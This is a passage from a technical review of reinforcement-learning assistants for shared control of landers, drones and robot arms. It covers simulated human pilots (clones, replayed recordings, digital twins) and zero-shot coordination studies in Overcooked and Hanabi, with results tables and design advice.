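where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual loss of the PPO algorithm and falls as the policy earns more reward. At $\lambda = 1$ the two parts have equal weight; at $\lambda = 9$ the reward has 90%. Because the weights always add up to 1, a high price changes the assistant's priorities without also inflating the size of each learning step.

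The training loop runs as follows:

1. The current clone gives a command for the present state.
2. The assistant draws a correction, and the vehicle executes the sum.
3. With probability 0.001, a different clone takes over at the next step. A clone therefore flies for 1,000 steps on average, which is also the longest an episode can last.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm estimates $J$ from the rewards collected, updates the network with the mixed loss and moves $\lambda$ up or down.

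For the first 100,000 of the 100 million steps, the assistant outputs zero while the network learns to predict how much reward the clones collect on their own.

The floor applies to the average over all clones and episodes, so an assistant can meet it while one clone still crashes often, if the others do well enough. A designer who wants to protect the weakest pilots should check each clone's crash rate separately or give each clone its own floor.

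### Few crashes, hardly any landings

Schaff and Walter trained one assistant with the clones, one with a laggy expert that repeated its last action 80% of the time, and one with a noisy expert that acted at random half the time. They flew every combination for 1,000 episodes. Each cell gives the share of lander episodes that landed on target, then the share that crashed.

| Assistant trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Cloned pilot |
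|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 38.9% / 56.7% | 19.9% / 79.4% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Laggy pilot | 55.2% / 39.7% | 49.3% / 49.5% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| Noisy pilot | 82.8% / 7.3% | 86.6% / 3.6% | 14.7% / 48.1% |
| Cloned pilots | 62.4% / 29.3% | 60.2% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 1.5% |

The assistant trained with the laggy expert barely helped the cloned pilot, which still crashed in 98.8% of episodes. Only the assistant trained with the clone brought its crash rate close to zero. However, the cloned pilot landed on target no more often with that assistant than alone. The assistant had neither the landing site's coordinates nor any reward for reaching it, so the clone had to steer there and couldn't.

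The noisy expert was the better training partner in most of the other cells. The assistant trained with it helped the laggy pilot far more than the assistant trained with the laggy pilot did. Schaff and Walter suggest that random commands expose the assistant to more varied situations. In early experiments, they also tried training with a mixture of all three pilots. The noisy and laggy pilots did slightly better, but the clone crashed much more often.

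In the drone task, the cells show how often the drone reached the target and how often it crashed.

| Assistant trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Cloned pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.6% / 23.4% | 77.2% / 21.2% | 1.8% / 90.0% |
| Laggy pilot | 6.0% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 7.5% | 0.5% / 18.3% |
| Noisy pilot | 70.0% / 20.2% | 91.7% / 0.2% | 0.4% / 75.8% |
| Cloned pilots | 68.6% / 20.0% | 86.8% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

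Here the assistant trained with the laggy expert prevented most crashes by stopping the pilot from flying much at all. The laggy pilot reached two thirds of its targets alone but only 6% with that assistant. The clone-trained assistant did not restrict the degraded experts in this way, and it was again the only one that kept the cloned pilot in the air.

### Sixteen people and a placebo

The human studies used only the assistants trained with cloned pilots. In the game, 16 people flew with the assistant and with a placebo that never changed a command, in random order and without being told which was which. Their average success rate with the assistant was about 90%, and every participant's improvement was statistically significant. The same people then used the assistant, without any retraining, to fly to floating points instead of landing, and all of them improved on this task too.

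The cloned pilot's 0.3% landing rate was a very poor predictor of people's 90%, but the clone was still a useful training partner. People could already steer and mainly needed help keeping the lander from tumbling, which the assistant had learned to provide by training with cloned pilots that tumbled constantly. An engineer who judged the assistant by the clone's landing rate would have rejected it.

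The drone study, also with 16 people, was less convincing. Seven participants succeeded significantly more often with the assistant, and 11 crashed significantly less often. This was also the study in which people complained of being overridden. One possible reason is that the reward favours slow, level flight, while a drone has to tilt to move horizontally. The clones may have made this worse. They crashed in 90% of flights on their own, so an assistant trained with them could have learned to treat a pilot's commands as mistakes.

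No person flew with the noisy-trained assistant, although it did better with both degraded experts in the game and landed more often with the cloned pilot. The studies show that an assistant trained with clones can help people it wasn't trained with, but they don't show whether the clones were necessary.

### Why clones break beside an assistant

A clone learns what to do in the situations its recordings contain. Its small errors lead it into slightly different situations, where its commands are less reliable, so its next error tends to be larger. While the assistant is still learning, it also leads the clone into unfamiliar situations by trying corrections that no recorded pilot experienced.

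Suppose that a clone has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations in its data, and that it never finds its way back. The probability that it is still inside after 300 steps, or six seconds of Lunar Lander, is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a cloned pilot has a 1% chance per step of leaving the recorded data and never returns, only about 5% of 300-step runs stay inside the data to the end, and an average run spends roughly two thirds of its time outside. If the assistant's pushes double the chance of leaving to 2%, the share of runs that stay inside falls to 0.2%. Even a very good clone, with a 0.1% chance per step, spends a larger share of longer runs outside the data, about 41 of 300 steps but 149 of 600.

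This arithmetic counts the time spent outside but not how far the vehicle drifts once there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on proofs that the drift can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the person being copied flies stably. For example, a deviation that grows by 2% per step is about 380 times larger after 300 steps. A clone can therefore crash even if it closely matches held-out recordings.

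Their analysis supports two remedies, for different kinds of vehicle. The first is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of commands and carries it out before taking a new observation. This limits the drift if the vehicle is stable without feedback, meaning that two copies that start slightly apart and receive the same commands converge. A robot arm whose commands are target positions is stable in this sense, because its internal controller pulls it to each target. A drone under raw thrust and torque commands is not, because a small tilt keeps growing while the sequence runs. A drone whose flight software holds a commanded velocity is in between, because a position error persists but doesn't grow.

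For unstable vehicles, the software has to disturb some of the recorded flights. It adds a small random disturbance to each command on its way to the vehicle but stores the command the pilot actually gave, so the data show how the pilot recovers. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving the other flights undisturbed, because a clone trained only on disturbed flights learns a slightly shifted path. Their guarantee assumes a pilot who responds to the current state without delay and always recovers from small upsets. Novices react late and don't always recover, so the method is worth trying with them, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

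A second failure, which is harder to notice, is that a clone that receives its own previous command may learn to repeat it. This can score well because people rarely change a command from one fiftieth of a second to the next. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) documents a clear case with a drone, although the clone copied a planning program rather than a person. Its median velocity error on held-out data was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions in simulation. Lee swapped individual inputs with those from other moments and found that a different previous command shifted the output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas a different camera image or goal shifted it by 0.01. When Lee removed the previous command, the clone copied the measured velocity instead.

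The first successes came from a method called DAgger, in which the clone flies, the expert supplies the right command for each situation the clone reaches, and the clone also trains on those commands. The success rate rose to about 21% and then stopped improving. Lee's expert was a program that could label every frame, which a person can't do. A person can instead take over the controls when the clone gets into trouble, which yields similar data more slowly.

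Reaction time causes a further mismatch. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. An observation from 10 steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current observation did. In these tasks, a policy that always acted on a delayed observation succeeded as often as one that used action chunks. The delay also makes a simulated pilot react late, as a person does. However, the study aimed to train policies that complete the task, and it did not test whether delayed clones reproduce people's mistakes.

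### Replaying the recordings instead

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues had the simulated pilot replay pieces of the recordings instead of using a cloned network. In their experiments, the human pilot moves a small replica arm, and a robot arm follows its position to fit a gear between other gears, insert a peg or thread a nut onto a bolt, all with less than a millimetre of clearance. Less than five minutes of recordings per task was enough to build the simulated pilot, and the recordings may include failures.

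The method is called k-nearest-neighbour retrieval. A command consists of a target position $p$, an orientation $q$ and a gripper opening $u$. The distance between two commands is

$$d(a, a') = \alpha_1 \lVert p - p'\rVert + \alpha_2\, d_{\text{rot}}(q, q') + \alpha_3\, |u - u'|,$$

where $d_{\text{rot}}$ is the angle between the orientations and the weights $\alpha$ are those that predict the recorded commands best. The simulated pilot finds the $k$ recorded commands nearest to its current one and picks one at random, favouring the closest. If the probabilities are proportional to $e^{-d}$, for instance, three candidates at distances of 1, 2 and 4 have chances of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

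The simulated pilot then plays back 5 to 15 consecutive commands from that point in the recording, which takes a third of a second to a second at the real arm's rate of 15 commands a second. Without these sequences, it could jump between recordings at every step and never complete a movement.

Sha and colleagues also add random disturbances, so that the assistant meets situations just beyond the recordings. A gate $m_t$ between 0 and 1 scales the disturbance at each step:

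$$m_t = 0.8\,m_{t-1} + 0.2\,b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Starting from zero, three 1s in a row raise the gate to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49, and each 0 after that lowers it by a fifth. The simulated pilot therefore has shaky and calm phases. Only the strength varies smoothly, because the direction is drawn afresh at every step, so the noise cannot represent a person who leans steadily to one side.

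Retrieval works here for the same reason that action chunks do. Each recorded command is a position for the arm to move to, so if the assistant has pushed the arm somewhere unusual, the retrieved command moves it back toward a position where a real person once held it. A recorded thrust setting has no such effect on a drone. The same thrust that slowed one descent could flip a drone that is already tilting. Sha and colleagues did not test any aircraft.

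They trained the assistant in a simulator whose friction and control settings they had tuned to match the real arm. Unlike Schaff and Walter's assistant, this one receives the positions of both parts and a bonus for completing the task. The penalty on the size of its corrections has a fixed weight.

### How five simulated pilots fared

The cross-play test used five simulated pilots. Each cell lists the average progress in gear meshing, peg insertion and nut threading, in that order, over 1,000 trials. A score of 1 means the task was completed.

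| Pilot | No assistant | Assistant trained with retrieval pilot | Assistant trained with cloned pilot | Diffusion assistant, from expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.97, 0.94, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.65 | 0.96, 0.44, 0.00 | 0.96, 0.89, 0.24 |
| Noisy | 0.92, 0.91, 0.24 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.69 | 0.91, 0.44, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.25 |
| Expert | 0.99, 0.99, 0.61 | 0.98, 0.93, 0.74 | 0.98, 0.44, 0.00 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.28 |
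| Cloned | 0.84, 0.71, 0.03 | 0.97, 0.83, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.34 |
| Retrieval | 0.87, 0.85, 0.16 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.46, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.27 |

The retrieval-trained assistant helped most where the pilot struggled, especially in nut threading. With strong pilots, it sometimes lowered scores slightly. The expert's score fell from 0.99 to 0.93 in peg insertion and from 0.99 to 0.98 in gear meshing. The laggy pilot's score in peg insertion also fell slightly. A score of 0.93 could mean that every attempt stopped about a centimetre short or that 7 in 100 failed completely. Complete failures would matter much more to an operator.

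The assistant trained with the clone made even the clone perform worse. Sha and colleagues think that the assistant's early corrections pushed the clone into unfamiliar situations, where the pair almost never earned the bonus for finishing. The assistant then learned to collect smaller rewards instead, such as those for staying upright and pressing gently. On their own, the two simulated pilots had been nearly equal at gear meshing (0.84 for the clone and 0.87 for retrieval), so no one could have told from those scores which would make the better training partner.

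Two features of the comparison favour retrieval. First, the clone learned from the same few minutes of data, stretched to 2,000 episodes by shifting and rotating whole recordings, whereas Schaff and Walter probably had up to half an hour of play from each person. Second, the expert was a network trained on 2,000 successful runs of the retrieval-trained assistant with its pilot, and the laggy and noisy pilots were degraded versions of that expert. All three therefore moved much as that assistant and its pilot did together. The cloned pilot was the least related to that team, and with it the diffusion assistant did better than the retrieval-trained one at both peg insertion and nut threading.

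### Gears, pegs and nuts with real people

Sixteen male students tested the assistant on the real arm, alternating between assisted and unassisted trials. The twelve novices did either gear meshing or peg insertion. The other four, who had experience with such arms, did nut threading. Each student made 10 attempts in each condition for gear meshing, 8 for peg insertion or 5 for nut threading.

Success rates rose in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and participants reported less effort and more satisfaction. Completion times generally fell. On the study's project page, comparisons of the same person with and without help show a drop from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds for the gear and from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds for the peg. In one nut-threading comparison, success rose from 40% to 100%, but with five attempts per method, that is probably a change from two successes to five.

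The gear-meshing novices also tried the clone-trained assistant. It did worse than the retrieval-trained one on success, time and ratings, including ratings of whether the assistant had understood what they intended. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of simulated pilot affects real users, but it comes from one task with no more than a dozen people.

The participants knew which method they were using. They were told to make coarse movements and leave the fine corrections to the assistant, which would complete the insertion once the part was close. The simulated pilot is based on the assumption that people command the arm in the same way with and without help, but these instructions told participants to command it differently when they had help. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that people may change their behaviour once assisted. The assistant evidently still worked in these tasks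 despite the change, perhaps because a coarser command still points to roughly the same place.

The assistant also improved the recordings themselves. Sha and colleagues trained two fully automatic gear-meshing policies on 34 successful demonstrations each, one set recorded with the assistant and the other without. The policy trained on assisted demonstrations grasped the gear in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in 9. The other policy grasped it 6 times and never inserted it. Anyone building a simulated pilot should be careful with assisted recordings, however, because the assistant has removed many of the human errors that the next assistant needs to be trained on. The log should store the person's raw command separately from the corrected one.

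### Digital twins of disoriented pilots

Spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses the sense of which way is up, contributed to 367 fatal accidents in US general aviation between 2003 and 2021, according to a Federal Aviation Administration report cited in *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks*. In *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants*, Mannan, Hansen and colleagues (2024) built simulated pilots, which they call digital twins, with this problem. They used the twins to choose among assistants they had trained by other means.

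The recordings came from 34 blindfolded people strapped into a machine that rolls like an upside-down pendulum. They lay on their backs, so they could not sense their angle from gravity, and used a joystick to stay near the balance point. Reaching 60 degrees on either side counted as a crash. Each person did forty 100-second trials, giving almost 38 hours of data in total. A second group of 31 people did a similar task on a screen, balancing a disc of dots while half the dots jumped about at random.

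Mannan and colleagues trained 40 networks on the first group's recordings and chose three to represent good, medium and bad pilots. They then retrained the same three designs on the screen task, using three people at each level. Running alone for 90 seconds, the twins from the rolling machine crashed 7, 9 and 27 times, from good to bad. Those from the screen task crashed 17, 40 and 23 times, so the "medium" twin was the worst.

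The assistants only made suggestions, so this arrangement is looser than shared control. A twin accepted a suggestion 80% of the time and carried it out about 0.4 seconds later, with a little added error. The best of 21 candidate assistants had inferred a reward from recordings of good human balancers. It cut the six twins' total crashes from 123 to 37. An assistant that directly imitated good balancers increased crashes for four of the six twins.

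Twenty new people then tried the top five candidates on the screen task, where arrows showed the suggested direction. They moved the stick as suggested within 0.45 seconds only about 44% of the time. The twins were assumed to follow suggestions 80% of the time, a rate taken from studies of quite different decisions, such as whether to trust a self-driving car. The difference is large when a recovery takes several correct moves. If each decision were independent, a twin would follow three suggestions in a row 51% of the time and a person about 9%.

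The assistants trained by reinforcement learning initially prevented more crashes than the two that imitated people, as tests with the twins had predicted, but participants trusted them less. One of the reinforcement-learning assistants also made participants move faster, and its suggestions conflicted with their steering far more often. Mannan and colleagues retrained each assistant on the moments when earlier participants had steered against its suggestions, and 70% of participants preferred the retrained version. However, they followed its suggestions slightly less often, and they always used it second, so familiarity may explain part of the preference.

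The trial provides little evidence of an overall benefit. To rule out learning effects, Mannan and colleagues combined crashes, recoveries and steering errors into one score. They found no significant difference between the unassisted runs a week apart, or between the unassisted runs and the first assisted runs in the second week. The second comparison also shows no significant effect of assistance on the score in that session. With four people per assistant, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The twins helped narrow 21 candidates to five, but could not predict how people would respond to the suggestions.

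### Choosing and checking a copied pilot

With only a few minutes of recordings, retrieval is the better choice, provided that commands are positions the machine holds by itself. For a drone with raw thrust controls and as little data, there is better evidence for a control-equation pilot or a noisy expert. Separate clones are reasonable with perhaps half an hour of recordings from each of several people, especially if some of the flights include disturbances. With hours of data, the designer can group people by skill, but the results from the twins show that each copy still needs to be checked against the people it represents. For an assistant that gives advice, the designer should measure how often people follow it, because recordings of solo flying don't include this information.

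Before training, it helps to measure the distance from each recorded situation to the nearest one in a different flight, and to find the distance that 99% of these measurements fall below. During training, the simulated pilot's actions are guesses at any step where the situation is farther than this from every recorded one. If the share of such steps rises as the assistant learns, the assistant is adapting to the guesses.

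| Failure sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The clone matches held-out recordings, but a different goal or position hardly changes its command | It repeats its previous command | Remove that input, check that velocity has not replaced it, and add data from situations the clone reaches |
| The clone flies well for a few seconds, then drifts away | Small errors compound | Record flights with small disturbances; use action chunks if the vehicle is stable without feedback |
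| The clone does worse with the assistant it trained with than alone | Corrections push it outside the recordings | Limit corrections early in training; switch to retrieval; record people flying with an early version |
| The pair almost never earns the success bonus | The simulated pilot never gets close enough | Start some episodes near the goal |
| Crashes disappear, but the vehicle rarely arrives | The reward favours hovering, or the clone cannot steer | Fly the assistant with a competent pilot before changing the reward |
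| A strong pilot does worse with help | The assistant learned to distrust commands | Add competent partners; raise the penalty on large corrections |
| The copies' crash rates don't match those of the people they represent | The copy has a different skill level | Compare crashes and stick reversals person by person, and discard poor matches |

At least one person's recordings should be kept out of the assistant's training. A clone built from those recordings provides an easy first cross-play test, although it shares the weaknesses of the other clones. If the assistant fails with this clone, a few short flights by the same person will show whether the problem lies in the assistant or the clone.

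## Training for partners the controller has not met

The cross-play tests in earlier sections showed how badly an assistant can do with a pilot unlike the one it trained with. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in cooperative games, under the name zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner at the first meeting. One approach, human-aware reinforcement learning, trains the learned player, called an agent, with a model of how people play. This model is usually a clone made the same way as the cloned pilots in the last section. The main alternative trains the agent with a varied population of artificial partners and needs no recordings of people.

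### Why self-play is safer against an opponent

Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft without ever meeting a person in training. It works there because a weak opponent costs the agent nothing. Let $V(\pi, \mu)$ be the agent's expected score when it follows policy $\pi$ and the other player follows $\mu$, and let $\pi^*$ and $\mu^*$ be the policies that ideal self-play would find. Then for any other player $\mu$,

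$$V(\pi^*, \mu) \ge V(\pi^*, \mu^*) \ \text{in a competitive game}, \qquad V(\pi^*, \mu) \le V(\pi^*, \mu^*) \ \text{in a cooperative one}.$$

When an agent plans for an ideal partner, any departure from ideal play can only lower the shared score, because the ideal partner already makes it as high as possible. Competition is different because an ideal opponent already holds the agent's score as low as possible, so the opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. When the person errs, the agent gets 1 instead of the 8 it planned for in the cooperative game, and 7 instead of 3 in the competitive one.

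Agents also learn less from self-play when they cooperate than when they compete. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that opponents keep exploiting each other's weaknesses, which forces both to try new things. Two cooperating copies have no reason to leave a routine that works, because neither gains by changing alone.

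### Which side to pass on

Suppose an agent meets people head-on in corridors, and 70% of people pass on the left. The agent has to pick the same side as the person. In self-play either side works perfectly, so the agent settles on one by chance. Half of training runs produce an agent that succeeds with 70% of people and half produce one that succeeds with 30%, for an average of 50%. An agent trained with a model of people learns to keep left and succeeds 70% of the time.

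To do better, the agent has to watch the person before it chooses a side. If a person's first step reveals their side with 90% reliability, an agent that follows this cue succeeds 90% of the time. The cue helps only when its reliability exceeds 70%. At 60% reliability, 46 people in 100 look as if they are going right, but 28 of them go left and only 18 go right, so the agent still does better by going left.

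Training with partners from both conventions rewards the agent for watching them, but the proportions may be wrong. If half the training partners keep left and half keep right, following even a cue that is right only 60% of the time improves results in training. With real people, that agent would succeed 60% of the time and do worse than one that always kept left. Setting the right proportions requires data about people.

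### A cooking game with a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. The game has five kitchens, including a ring that both cooks must travel in the same direction and one where a wall separates the cooks so that neither can make soup alone.

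For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and made two clones from separate halves of the data. One clone became a training partner. The other, the held-out human model, appeared only in tests. They compared three kinds of agent:

- The self-play agent trained with copies of itself.
- The population agent came from a group of three that trained with one another, where an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the worst.
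- The human-aware agent trained with the first clone, which the learning algorithm treated as part of the kitchen.

In most kitchens, the human-aware agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone. Without this schedule, it tended to leave all the work to a competent clone and never learned to cook.

The self-play and population agents scored well with partners of their own type and far worse with the held-out human model. The human-aware agent scored higher than both with that model, but lower than an agent trained with it. In the ring, self-play agents tried to go one way round and kept bumping into a partner going the other way until the partner gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and stood waiting for it while the partner filled the other.

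Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best rival in the other two. The type of agent significantly affected scores overall ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$), and the human-aware agent beat both self-play ($p = .01$) and the population ($p < .01$).

These figures leave out 41 episodes, many because the person was mostly watching the agent or getting in its way. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative episodes back, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = .06$). The weaker result is arguably more relevant to an assistant, since many first-time users will test what it does.

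The advantage was also smaller with people than with the held-out model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone can't do. A clone also behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so the human-aware agent may have succeeded because its training partner exposed it to more situations, not because that partner resembled a person. They thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

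### Beginners from saved versions

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that the key was variety among training partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting weights. Because the agents train separately, they can settle on different conventions. The method keeps three saved versions, or checkpoints, of each agent: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then trains with these 96 partners, one after another. The partners' weights are frozen, so the new agent must adapt to them.

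The checkpoints provide low-skill partners without extra training, since training passes through these stages anyway. A finished self-play agent is quick and never hesitates, but people in the later study spent much of the game standing still. An agent trained only with finished partners has never played with one who isn't doing their share. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with and without the earlier checkpoints.

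| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The range of partners' skill levels mattered more than the number of conventions. Training with four self-play agents and their checkpoints gave 8.4 deliveries with the human model, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 finished partners. Results improved up to about 32 agents and then levelled off, at 10.4 deliveries with 64 agents and 10.8 with 128.

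Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games, with every type of agent. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with the human-aware agent ($t(1707) = 7.8$, $p < .001$) or the self-play agent ($t(1707) = 12.3$, $p < .001$). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the human-aware agent, though this result was barely significant ($p = .047$).

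The human-aware agent was at a disadvantage here. Its clone was built from five recorded games per kitchen, split in half as before, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about 16. It also trained with one clone per kitchen, while the competing agent trained with 96 partners. The study therefore shows that a large, varied set of artificial partners can beat a single clone built from little data, but not that human data has no value. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with artificial partners.

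### Better human models from little data

A human-aware agent depends on the quality of its clone. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) makes the clone by training a network to play well through self-play across many kitchens, then adjusting it to the recordings. People are usually closer to good play than to random play, so the scarce recordings are needed only to teach the network how people differ from an expert.

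The tests used a simulated person, recorded in one game in each of 40 kitchens, with half of the games set aside for validation. A clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup in the test kitchens, while one that started from the expert did, even though the two predicted unseen moves about equally well. The simulated person, like real players, chose to wait in roughly 55% of steps, so a clone can score well by mostly predicting "wait". An agent trained with the clone that started from random weights did worse than one trained by plain self-play. Agents trained with clones that started from the expert did best in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. No real people took part, but the idea would be easy to try with a drone: train an expert that receives the goal, then adjust it to a few minutes of a novice's flying.

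A human model can also be much simpler than a network. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another a limited number of hints about what to play. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, modelled his own play as a weighted sum of 12 factors, such as the value of playing a card that fits. The best weights reproduced 64% of his 376 recorded decisions. He then searched for a second set of weights that scored highest when paired with this model.

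With 21 people it had not trained with, the resulting agent averaged 16.5 points out of 25, about 4 more than a leading agent trained without human data. It had learned to complement the human model rather than copy it, for example by discarding cards more readily so that its partner would have to do so less. One person's decisions were enough to prepare it for 21 others, perhaps because a model with only 12 weights has few ways to go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

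*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two Hanabi agents built on human data scored higher when playing with strangers than human experts who each had more than 500 hours of play. The experts kept a clear lead when they played with other experts, though there were few games in each group.

### Where the two approaches stand

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, compared the two approaches and got a different result from Strouse and colleagues. They added a kitchen where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In that kitchen, the agent trained with a cloned human did better with real people than agents trained by any existing method that used simulated partners.

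Liang and colleagues' own method combines the two sources. An encoder network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that represents the player's style. A decoder network then chooses moves given $z$ and the game so far. Each new $z$ gives a new partner, whose style may fall between those in the data. They trained the model on simulated partners, adjusted it with a small set of human games, and drew new values of $z$ from near the human average. The simulated partners widen the range of styles, and the human games correct how common each style is. The agent trained this way scored 60% and 43% above the best earlier method in the two kitchens they tested.

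Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent trained only with itself, but in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. When paired with people in two kitchens it had never seen, it outscored a fictitious co-play agent trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. This is close to an experiment Carroll and colleagues had proposed, and it supports their suspicion that a wide enough range of situations can partly replace a human model. The many-kitchen agent also bumped into people least often. A self-play method that adds random moves to the partner scored higher, but people rated the many-kitchen agents as better partners.

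In the newest study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six self-play partners across many kitchens, kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. When paired with people, it outscored all five agents it was compared with, including those trained with fictitious co-play and with Jha and colleagues' method.

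In tests with artificial partners, the agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearer pot held one onion and the farther pot held two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to drop its onion in the nearer pot, since it could rely on the partner to bring more. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup.

| Study | People | Highest score with people | Human data used by the winner | Rival trained on human data |
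|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Agent trained with a clone | Yes | – |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Fictitious co-play | No | Yes, with one clone per kitchen |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Simulated partners adjusted to people | Yes | Yes |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Self-play with random partner moves | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Varied partners in varied kitchens | No | No |

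Training only with varied simulated partners now produces agents that people play well with and like. But Zhang and colleagues did not test their agent against one trained on human data, so the question that divided the earlier studies is still open. The best-supported choice is to train mostly with simulated partners and use a few recordings of people to identify which of those partners resemble them. Human data matters most in tasks with several workable strategies, because simulation may never produce one that people use.

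High scores between agents are still a poor guide to scores with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used varied, deliberately imperfect training partners, yet teams that included one of its 40 human players generally scored lower than all-AI teams.

### Two cooks, one set of controls

In these games each player has a separate body. A cook with a bad partner can walk around them and make soup alone, so a clash of conventions loses a few seconds. A pilot and an assistant move the same vehicle, so a clash can be much worse. Suppose a tree stands ahead of a drone. The pilot steers right with a strength of 1. The assistant, trained with partners who always passed trees on the left, steers left with a strength of 1. If the system adds the commands, they cancel, and the drone flies straight into the tree, although either command alone would have avoided it.

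Training with unskilled partners may also teach a controller to take over too much. An agent paired with an untrained cook learns to do more of the work itself, which is usually harmless, but an assistant paired with an untrained pilot learns to override commands. This may be why people felt overridden by Schaff and Walter's drone assistant.

Suppose, for example, that the target is equally likely to be on the left or the right. An expert pilot steers toward it 95% of the time, a half-trained one 75% and an untrained one 50%. If the three are equally common in training, a command is right 73% of the time on average. An assistant that can't tell them apart will treat an expert's command as only 73% reliable. One that estimates the pilot's skill from the last few seconds can rely more on the expert's commands, much as Zhang and colleagues' agent adjusted to its partner's skill. But a drone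 close to the ground may not have that long.

The kitchens also lack the momentum and lag that make piloting unstable. A cook stops when the player stops, and every move takes effect at once, so nothing like pilot-induced oscillation can occur. An agent could therefore do well in every kitchen even if its design would add a dangerous delay to an aircraft's controls.

Evidence from shared control is limited and mixed. Training with varied simulated users prepared Backman and colleagues' assistant well for real people, but mixing pilot types in training made Schaff and Walter's cloned pilot crash more. Neither study used real people to compare training on a narrow set of partners with training on a wide one. The case for variety still applies here, because pilots differ in conventions and skill. However, the method of creating varied partners from random starting weights and checkpoints needs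 changes before anyone relies on it in an aircraft.

### Assembling a partner set

For a shared-control assistant, a reasonable set of training partners starts with several expert pilots that are given the goal, each trained from different random weights, plus a half-trained version of each. Pilots that act almost at random should be rare, and a penalty on large corrections should limit what the assistant learns from them. Pilots defined by control equations, with a range of gains and delays, expose the assistant to the risk of oscillation. Clones or replayed recordings of a few people add human habits. The wind, the payload and the target's position should also vary, for the same reason the kitchens did.

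Scripts can add kinds of pilot known to be missing from training, such as one who waits for the error to build up or one who loses track of the drone's heading. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for games. One language model describes distinct ways of playing and writes each one as a program, and another gives feedback on trial runs until the program behaves as described. The programs matched their descriptions in 66% of checks, compared with 43% for partners trained on rewards that a language model had written.

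Before training, it is worth checking that the partners really differ. Zhang and colleagues replay the same situations to every partner and compare their choices. Let $p_j(a)$ be the probability that partner $j$ chooses action $a$ in a given situation, and $m(a)$ the average of that probability over all $N$ partners. Their measure is equivalent to

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{a} p_j(a)\,\ln\frac{p_j(a)}{m(a)},$$

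which grows as the partners' choices move away from the group's average. If all partners act alike, $D$ is zero. If one partner goes left 90% of the time and another goes right 90% of the time, $D$ is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. For a continuous stick, the designer can first sort the commands into bins.

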